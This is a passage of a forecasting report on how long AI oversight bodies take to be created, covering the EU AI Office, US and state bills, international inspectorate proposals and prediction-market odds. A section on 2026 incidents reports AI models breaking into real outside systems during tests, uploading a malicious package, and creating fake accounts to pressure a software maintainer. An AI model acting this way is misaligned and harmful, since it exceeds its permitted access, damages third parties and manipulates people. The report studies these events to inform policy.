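ChatGPT made that omission hard to defend, because a national authority that checked one use of a model at a time might never examine the model itself. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that included an AI Office. The Commission created the office within its own staff in January 2024, six months before the Act entered into force. The chemical weapons inspectorate had also gained time by hiring staff before its treaty took effect.

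The best date for the AI Office's start as an overseer is 2 August 2025, when the Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models began. Its enforcement powers over those models started on 2 August 2026. The Office can demand documents, test a model and ask its maker to reduce a risk. The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model and fine the maker up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not the powers over general-purpose models.

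The powers take full legal effect in August 2026, as those of the chemical weapons inspectors did in April 1997. But companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into line with the Act.

The AI Office started supervising models 4.3 years after the Commission's proposal and got full powers after 5.3 years. These dates were 2.1 and 3.1 years after the Parliament's vote. The longer figures are better for forecasting a whole regulatory system, and the shorter ones for forecasting a body that legislators add to a bill already well advanced, as Congress added a safety review to Copeland's drug bill in 1938.

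China acted faster by giving power to an agency it already had, and its government did not have to persuade an elected opposition. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the rules took effect that August. They require companies to carry out a security assessment if the services they offer the public could influence opinion.

### State laws

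California passed a law on the most capable ("frontier") AI models only after dropping a proposed regulator. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have set up a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. Legislators later replaced the proposed division with a small board, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The state's emergency services office receives the incident reports and the attorney general can sue violators, so California did not need a new body.

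New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes that included creating an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee AI developers. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York had already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. If the office starts work on time, it will do so about a year after the December agreement and 1.8 years after the original bill.

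Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit is more intrusive than a published framework because an outsider checks whether the company did what it promised. But private auditors are not a public safety institution, and they have a reason to please the companies that pay them, as the steamboat inspectors of 1838 did.

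The states' progress could both help and hinder the creation of a federal regulator. A company that must satisfy three or more states has a reason to ask Congress for a single set of rules, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act promote it partly as a way to avoid a patchwork. But overriding the state laws would mean taking powers away from the states, and people who think the federal rules are too weak will fight that. A safety group criticised the June draft on those grounds. If Congress overrode the state laws, New York's office could lose most of its work soon after opening.

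### International bodies

In 2018 Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization in a conference paper. It would have started as a forum for governments to discuss common standards, with no inspection role.

In May 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence, with the authority to inspect systems and require audits. The following month the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Scholars published more detailed designs over the summer. A cautious estimate of the wait for an inspectorate would therefore count from mid-2023, which gives about 3.4 years so far. Counting from the 2018 paper would give at least eight years.

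In September 2024, the United Nations' expert advisory body on AI recommended an international scientific panel and a regular meeting of governments on AI policy. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, less than a year later, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts who assess evidence. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a company or a country, so the wait for an AI inspectorate continues, as the wait for a nuclear inspectorate did after the UN created its atomic energy commission in 1946.

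In September 2026 more than 20 leaders called for stronger international action on AI, possibly including a UN-backed body. The United States rejected a new global structure. It had taken the same position a year earlier, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

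American opposition is a serious obstacle because many of the leading developers are American. An inspectorate without the United States could not visit them, just as the atomic plan of 1946 was of little use without the Soviet Union. Other governments could still start with a smaller group, or with an agency that only sets standards. Such an agency might arrive fairly soon, but it would not be an "IAEA for AI" unless it had inspectors.

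### Have the 2026 incidents acted as a trigger?

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

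In another incident, during a test by the British institute in July, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. The institute was investigating its own test, the same kind of conflict of interest that led Congress to separate crash investigators from aviation regulators. Two American bills from the autumn of 2026 would create a separate board to investigate AI-driven attacks, but neither would give it authority over a British test.

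The incidents soon became part of the debate in Congress. In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam (D-Virginia) wanted to add rules on model containment to the FRONTIER Act. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he was also pushing for a committee vote in September. Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do, and asked for a vote on their testing bill. On 16 September, a bipartisan group urged House leaders to act immediately, according to U.S. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

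Nothing passed before the election. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could ruin them. In most of the older cases, politicians eventually overcame powerful companies' opposition to a regulator, but in September 2026 some company leaders were asking for regulation and the president was refusing it.

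The incidents do not yet count as a trigger under the definition used here, because no law or order creating an oversight body has followed them. It is too early to rule them out, since four months had passed by early December and only five of the 16 earlier triggers had led to a law or order that quickly.

The incidents could still become a trigger for legislation. They gave the sponsors of existing bills a concrete example, and past triggers worked fastest when a bill was ready. The bill to put the testing centre into law had already cleared its committee, and the FRONTIER Act had been introduced. Solender observes that Congress now cooperates across party lines mostly after crises.

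The reasons for doubt are at least as strong. The incidents killed nobody, and the public learned of several from the companies' own reports. They resemble aviation's near misses more than its crashes. Even the Target and Equifax breaches, which did far more visible harm, led to no review board.

The effect of the incidents is also hard to separate from that of other events in 2026. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned in September that their companies' products could threaten humanity's existence, and Solender links several of the new proposals to those warnings. The administration had expanded its testing agreements in May and signed its order in June, before Anthropic disclosed any of the incidents. If an AI law passes in 2027, future historians could easily credit the incidents with changes that were already on the way.

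So far, the incidents seem to have had more effect on what legislators want in their bills than on the bills' chances of passing. The executive branch responded mainly with an accord and a coordinating group, neither of which needed a vote or gave anyone power over a company.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to its clients, gives them 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44.

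The change removes the obstacle that mattered in September, because a Democratic Speaker will decide what the House votes on. Democrats will also run the committees, and control of a committee helped Steagall and Sarbanes. Cantwell is in line to lead Senate Commerce. Representative Ted Lieu of California has suggested a bipartisan select committee on AI to his party's leaders.

Every bill still pending will expire when the current Congress ends, including the FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Sanders–Casar ban and the bill for the testing centre. Sponsors can reintroduce them within days, but committees will have to vote again. The lag is still measured from the first proposal, even if a bill is reintroduced.

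Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. If every member voted, Democrats would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. By WilmerHale's count, they would have to win over at least 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators, even if no Democrat disagreed. Most bills need the support of 60 senators to reach a vote, so Democrats would need at least five Republican senators even without a veto. Hawley's support for binding tests shows that they could win some Republican votes, but winning five seems far more likely than winning twelve.

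A strong regulator is therefore unlikely unless Trump changes his mind or a new president takes office. A weaker measure, such as establishing the testing centre in law, has a better chance because Republicans on the House science committee have already voted for it. Even if Trump reluctantly accepted an oversight body, it could lack money or leaders, as the Chemical Safety Board did.

The new majority can investigate without the president's approval. WilmerHale expects Democrats to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how companies test their models and whether staff cuts and leadership changes have weakened CAISSI. Like Pecora's hearings on Wall Street, these investigations could expose failures that companies have kept private.

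But WilmerHale reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the election was not a vote for a frontier AI regulator. Congress may focus on those subjects, and an agency built to deal with them might not have anyone who could test whether a model can break into computers.

### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

The table leaves out the UN panel, the Super Intelligence Force and the laws of California and Illinois, because none of them created a safety institution. A plus sign again marks a minimum wait.

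| Body | First serious proposal | Trigger | Legal creation | First operation | Full powers | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI regulator | Spring 2016 (September 2023 if only legislators' plans count) | None yet | Not created | None | None | 10.5+ (3.2+) |
| UK AI Security Institute | April 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | November 2023 (no statute) | By May 2024 | No binding powers | About 1 |
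| US testing institute, now CAISSI | November 2023 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | November 2023 (no statute) | By November 2024 | No binding powers | About 1 |
| EU AI Office | April 2021 (June 2023 for the Office itself) | None clear | January 2024 (Commission decision) | August 2025 | August 2026 | 4.3 (2.1) |
| New York's AI office | December 2025 (March 2025 for the original bill) | None | December 2025, with later amendments | Due January 2027 | Due January 2027 | About 1 if on time (1.8) |
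| US board to investigate AI-driven attacks | September 2026 | Possibly the 2026 incidents | Not created | None | None | 0.2+ |
| International AI inspectorate | Mid-2023 (2018 for an international AI organisation) | None | Not created | None | None | 3.4+ (8+) |

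## How forecasts about AI oversight bodies compare with the record

Most published forecasts of AI oversight bodies are close to the historical rates for bodies of similar strength. The main exception is an international inspectorate, which forecasters have expected to arrive far sooner than any past inspectorate did. A US regulator able to order AI companies to correct dangerous models has roughly a 10% chance of operating by the end of 2028.

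### What forecasters have predicted

Most of the forecasts come from a few websites. Metaculus combines estimates from volunteers and scores their accuracy. People bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket and Kalshi. A bet that costs 30 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens implies a chance of about 30%.

The question with the most forecasters was Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, from an annual contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten (ACX). In July 2026, its 820 forecasters gave a 21% chance that a statute or order would impose a new safety requirement on AI developers that year. Manifold's copy of the question, under the same title, stood at 26% in May, when the White House was considering a vetting system for new models. One trader, relying on an AI model's estimate, went from 12% to 45% after that news. But according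 to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the order that President Trump signed in June explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release.

The real-money markets covered only whether an AI bill would become law in 2026. Kalshi's price implied a 32% chance in March, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*. Polymarket's implied 30% in mid-May, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, and 9% in early June, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. Polymarket had only about $1,900 available to trade against in May, so one person could have moved the price a lot.

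Other questions had later deadlines. In 2025, 72 people on Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* gave a 10% chance that the government could block the release of frontier models before 2028. That December, Manifold traders gave a 16% chance that the US would have an AI regulator modelled on the FDA by the end of 2027. But Manifold's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* lists a related market at 49% on whether developing frontier models will require a licence by 2028. The two Manifold figures are hard to reconcile, because a licensing requirement would need a body to issue the licences.

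Forecasters were more optimistic about international bodies. In December 2024, 69 people on Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency* (2023) gave a 50% chance of an agency like the IAEA being created before 2030. A year later, Manifold traders put the same question at 66%, according to *Which country or union will be the first*, which also lists a 40% chance of a global AI organisation by the end of 2028.

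Forecasters have become less confident that a weaker body will be established. Metaculus' *Will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established* resolves yes if an organisation with at least three members from the G7, a group of large rich democracies, is established before 2029. The forecast was 46% in September 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025). By July 2026 it was 35%, with 86 forecasters.

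Comparing these figures with the record requires separate rates for strong and weak bodies. The 13 past regulators with binding powers over companies took a combined 164 years to open after they were first proposed, a hazard rate of 0.079 a year. In the other 16 cases, 13 bodies opened over a combined 87 years of waiting, a rate of 0.15 a year.

| Body and deadline | Source | Forecast | Chance at the historical rate |
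|---|---|---|---|
| US government veto over frontier models, before 2028 | Metaculus, June 2025 | 10% | 18% |
| US regulator like the FDA, by end of 2027 | Manifold, December 2025 | 16% | 15% |
| AI safety organisation with three G7 members, before 2029 | Metaculus, July 2026 | 35% | 31% |
| Global AI organisation, by end of 2028 | Manifold, December 2025 | 40% | 22% with binding powers, 37% without |
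| AI agency like the IAEA, before 2030 | Metaculus, December 2024 | 50% | 40% for all bodies |

The last row makes the 50% forecast look better than it is, because the general rate includes response teams and advisory agencies as well as inspectorates. The two inspectorates, for nuclear material and chemical weapons, took about 16 and 13 years respectively.

Few forecasting questions about AI oversight bodies have resolved, so there is little evidence about forecasters' accuracy. Manifold's market on whether a new US agency would be created by the end of 2024 stood at 13% in September 2024 and resolved no. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* records a final forecast of 1% for a binding AI law before 2026, and none passed. Anyone who routinely predicts that no new agency will be created within a short period will look accurate most of the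 time.

A 2023 workshop that Metaculus held with the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, did worse at forecasting executive action. Participants gave a 15% chance that the US government would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered this in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Only about 20 people took part, with five or six answering each question. Still, the example suggests that forecasters should consider separately what a president can do alone and whether it will last.

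### How the wording decides the answer

Manifold's *Will the U.S. create a new federal agency to regulate AI*, which had a deadline of the end of 2024, set unusually careful rules. The body needed its own full-time federal employees and authority to regulate AI generally. Advisory boards did not count, nor did offices that used only their parent agency's existing powers. These rules excluded the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which was already testing models in 2024. A question about any federal body working on AI safety would have resolved yes.

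But a signed law would have counted in the same market even if the agency had not opened, so its forecast was not necessarily for a working regulator. In the historical cases, the median wait between signing and opening was about eight months, and the Chemical Safety Board took seven years to open.

Manifold's *Will a regulatory body modeled on the FDA regulate AI* resolves yes only if the body regulates some part of AI and at least two mainstream outlets call it an "FDA for AI" or something similar. A weak regulator could therefore count, while a strong one that reporters compared to the aviation authorities instead would not.

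The betting markets on a federal law don't require the law to create an oversight body. Under Kalshi's rules, a law that stopped Americans from using foreign chatbots would be enough. Polymarket's 2025 version, quoted in Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*, would have resolved yes if a law banned using AI for certain purposes, such as dealing with customers. The ACX question counts only requirements that depend on a model's general capability, so a law protecting children from chatbots might resolve Polymarket's question yes and the ACX question no.

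On Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, 26 people gave a 26% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030. On a separate question, 22 people gave a 16% chance that both countries would be parties to such a treaty. The lower figure makes sense because a government can sign a treaty and never ratify it, but the groups are too small to give a precise estimate of the difference.

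A prediction market with only four traders can give inconsistent probabilities. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* at one point implied a 69% chance of a safety law before 2029 but only 66% before 2030, although any law in force before 2029 would also meet the later deadline.

How long an oversight body takes to arrive seems to depend heavily on its type. The UN's AI panel and the American and British testing institutes each took about a year or less. Only two of the 13 past regulators were operating within two years of their first proposal, and the median lag was seven years. A forecaster asked whether "an AI oversight body" will exist in two years could therefore reasonably answer 15% or 90%, depending on what counts as one.

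### A US regulator by the end of 2028

Suppose the question is whether, on 31 December 2028, a federal body will have the staff and legal power to order a frontier developer to correct, restrict or withdraw an unsafe model. An existing agency counts if Congress gives it this power, even if the agency has not used it.

The regulator's power must come from a new statute, because otherwise someone could argue that the regulator already exists. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills says this was the first time American export controls were applied directly to an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But export law was not written for this purpose, and a later administration could stop using it this way without asking Congress.

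The historical chance depends on when one starts counting. One could count from Scherer's article of spring 2016, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023, or the bill House members unveiled in July 2026 to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). As of early December 2026, 2.1 years remain.

| Proposal counted from | Years waited so far | Chance by end of 2028, all 29 cases | Chance using only the 13 regulators |
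|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2016 | 10.5 | 0% | 0% (0 of 4) |
| September 2023 | 3.2 | 11% | 18% (2 of 11) |
| July 2026 | 0.4 | 25% | 15% (2 of 13) |
| Any date, at a constant rate | Any | 19% | 15% |

A regulator is still possible despite the zeros. Only four of the past regulators had not opened after 10.5 years, and none of them happened to open in the next two. With so few cases, the constant rate is more useful. The rate for regulators fits the question best, and it gives a probability of 15%.

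That figure is an average over years with and without a trigger. At the rates for all types of body, the chance over 2.1 years would be about 9% without a trigger and 54% after one. Someone who regards the incidents of summer 2026 as a trigger will give a much higher forecast, though no law had followed them by early December.

The second method multiplies the chance that a law passes by the chance that the regulator then opens in time. The numbers used for the chance of a law are judgements, but readers can at least see what the forecaster is assuming.

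By early December 2026, Congress had three serious plans for a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists the revised FRONTIER Act, a draft of the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require a licence for each advanced model. These are stronger than most of the plans Congress was considering that summer, but to enact any of them, even the new Democratic Congress will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

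A veto override looks unlikely. It would need at least 34 Republicans, and *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that only seven of the 26 House members who founded the caucus in November were Republicans. Without a new shock, 7% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a law with these powers is enacted in 2027–2028, mostly because Trump might decide he wants one, perhaps to give his own vetting scheme a firmer legal basis.

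An AI disaster would improve the odds. The historical cases had a trigger about once every 18 years, which would imply an 11% chance of one by the end of 2028. AI models broke into several companies' systems in 2026 alone, so 30% seems fairer for an event serious enough to change the politics. If Congress and the president then had a 35% chance of agreeing on a strong law, the total would be:

30% × 35% + 70% × 7% = 15%

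The new regulator would also have to open in time. If the law is equally likely to pass at any point from July 2027 to December 2028, and the regulator takes as long to open as one of the 13 past regulators chosen at random, it has a 56% chance of opening by the deadline. Some of those 13 cases were new powers for agencies that already had inspectors, so 50% is a safer estimate.

Modern rule-making can be slow even after a law has passed. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a research organisation, points out that the 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident four years later. An AI regulator would also have to define an unsafe model before it could order anyone to fix one.

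Multiplying 15% by 50% gives about 8%, roughly half the historical estimate. The historical estimate is higher partly because its rate includes years in which a law had already passed and the body only had to open, whereas Congress has not yet passed an AI law. The rate also leaves out proposals that failed for good. In addition, the second method accounts for a particular president's opposition during most of the period.

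However, it probably misses some routes to a law. Sponsors could attach an AI regulator to a defence bill or trade it for something the president wants. A final forecast of about 10% allows for these routes. If Trump endorsed one of the bills, 25% or more would be reasonable.

### An international inspectorate by the end of 2029

A strict version of the IAEA question is whether international inspectors will be checking frontier AI developers in both the United States and China by 31 December 2029. Counting from the proposals of mid-2023, the chance is 11% based on all 29 cases and 27% based on the constant rate. Both estimates draw on many bodies that needed no treaty. Neither of the two real inspectorates opened within about six and a half years of being proposed.

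Guest (2023), in *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*, gives a better estimate that starts from the politics of a possible US–China agreement to restrict dangerous training runs, with inspections of data centres. He assumes a "risk awareness moment", after which officials and the public are worried enough for extreme measures to become possible. If that happened in both countries and advocates pushed hard, he thought there was about a 40% chance of serious negotiations that would eventually succeed. He estimated that a signed agreement would then take about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight.

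Guest based his four-year forecast on five groups of past agreements. Negotiations lasted 3.4 years on average for nuclear arms deals between Washington and Moscow, and 2.9 years for multilateral agreements since 1945. Safeguards agreements between the IAEA and richer countries took 9.4 years. He weighted the groups to get 4.5 years, then shortened this mainly because he expected fear of AI to make governments hurry.

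The safeguards agreements are the closest match for an inspectorate, but the forecaster gave them only 20% of the weight. He also thought there was a 70% chance that an AI agreement would be in force, or mostly followed informally, within six months of signature. The chemical weapons treaty entered into force more than four years after it was signed.

A follow-up report from the Bristol AI Safety Centre estimates that inspections might begin six to twelve months after an agreement takes effect, or sooner with preparation. It mentions the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, whose preparatory commission started the same year. That precedent is less encouraging than the quick start suggests, because the treaty has never entered into force and the commission cannot carry out the on-site inspections the treaty provides for.

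Even on Guest's figures, an inspectorate by the end of 2029 is unlikely. Governments would have to sign by about mid-2029 to leave six months for the first inspections. If the alarm had already begun in both countries in December 2026, his range would imply about a 13% chance of signing by mid-2029, assuming a lognormal curve, which allows for long delays. Multiplying by the 40% chance that negotiations succeed lowers this to about 5%.

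The Bristol report gave the alarm a 60% chance of happening by 2026, but it has not clearly begun, and the US government still rejects international control of AI. Chatham House says China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. A fair forecast is therefore about a 2% or 3% chance of inspections in both the US and China.

An organisation that only compares test results is much more likely than an inspectorate. Chinese, Emirati and European rules or company frameworks already call for closer testing of powerful models, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. Governments could share testing methods without letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory. Metaculus's 35% forecast for a new organisation with three G7 members is plausible for this kind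 of body, but it does not measure the chance of an inspectorate.

### Is AI different?

One reason to expect AI oversight bodies to arrive sooner is that leading companies are asking for rules, whereas businesses fought many of the regulators in the record that took longest to create. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for example, calls for a national framework built on ideas that the states have already tried.

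But OpenAI's plan asks for much less than a regulator with power over releases. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a federal centre would test models before release but could not block them, and that a company could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. This kind of testing might lose its support if Congress added a power to withdraw models.

The speed with which the testing institutes were set up is good evidence that more voluntary bodies will be set up quickly, but not that regulators will. The Option Space similarly notes that the release of ChatGPT led to new safety institutes but no binding international agreement.

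Existing draft bills should help more, though mainly after a shock. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, surveyed 350 foreign-policy experts. More than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep pace with AI by 2035 (Brandt and Segal, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*).

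Forecasters may underestimate how much a disaster would matter. Participants at the 2023 workshop put the chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 at 10%, or 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first. In the historical cases, a trigger raises the chance that a body opens within three years from 13% to about 68%. The comparison is loose because the workshop's definition of "moderate" included any AI disaster that made one senior official of a major power express concern, and a disaster that only just met that definition might change little.

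One argument for expecting AI oversight bodies to arrive more slowly is the rivalry between the United States and China. US officials fear that rules would help China, while China has little reason to trust inspections that the United States might use to learn its methods. The Soviet Union resisted nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors for similar reasons. The rivalry mainly delays an international body, but it also gives American companies an argument against a domestic regulator.

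The relationship between Washington and the states is harder to judge. None of the three strong federal bills would override stricter state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. This avoids a fight with the states but removes one of the industry's main reasons to want a federal law. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Politicians may see less need for a regulator if the audits look credible, and more if the audits uncover serious failures.

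The few AI cases don't yet justify a different rate for regulators. The European Union's AI Office was created 4.3 years after it was first proposed, faster than the median, while an American regulator proposed in 2016 still doesn't exist. Adding these two cases and New York's office to the 13 past regulators would give a rate between 0.077 and 0.083 a year, depending on whether New York's office opens on time. This is close to the original 0.079. Specific knowledge, such as the president's position or the state of a bill, is a better reason to depart from the original rate.

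### If AI can replace AI researchers in 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to advance much faster than most institutions are created. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

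Their main evidence was an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November. This is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to doubt the precision of the new median dates, which range from February 2027 to mid-2028 depending on the method.

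At the historical rate, a US regulator with binding powers has about an 8% chance of opening by the end of 2027. The real chance is probably nearer 2%, because Congress would have to pass a strong law within months and the president would have to accept it. If Lifland and colleagues are right about when AI will be able to replace top researchers, the bodies overseeing it then will almost certainly be those that already exist or are about to open. In the United States, oversight would consist of voluntary federal testing, whatever the administration can do with export controls, and a few state laws. The European AI Office has stronger powers, but it may have little control over a system an American company uses only inside its own laboratories.

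Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. On Guest's estimate, negotiations that began in early 2027 would produce a signed agreement in about 2031, so the pause would have to last about four years unless the negotiators were unusually quick. Traders in Manifold's market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* gave a 23% chance of an enforced international halt by the end of 2033.

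The comparison is less bleak if AI progress slows. At the constant historical rate, an American regulator has a 38% chance of opening by the end of 2032. A few more years would also give a new president and at least two more Congresses a chance to act.

AI could speed up some of the work of creating a regulator, such as drafting rules or checking companies' reports, but this work seldom caused the delay. The Securities Act, for example, took only weeks to draft after more than a decade of inaction. AI that visibly replaced researchers or office workers might shorten such a delay by frightening voters. But it would also make the leading companies richer and persuade governments that they must not fall behind.
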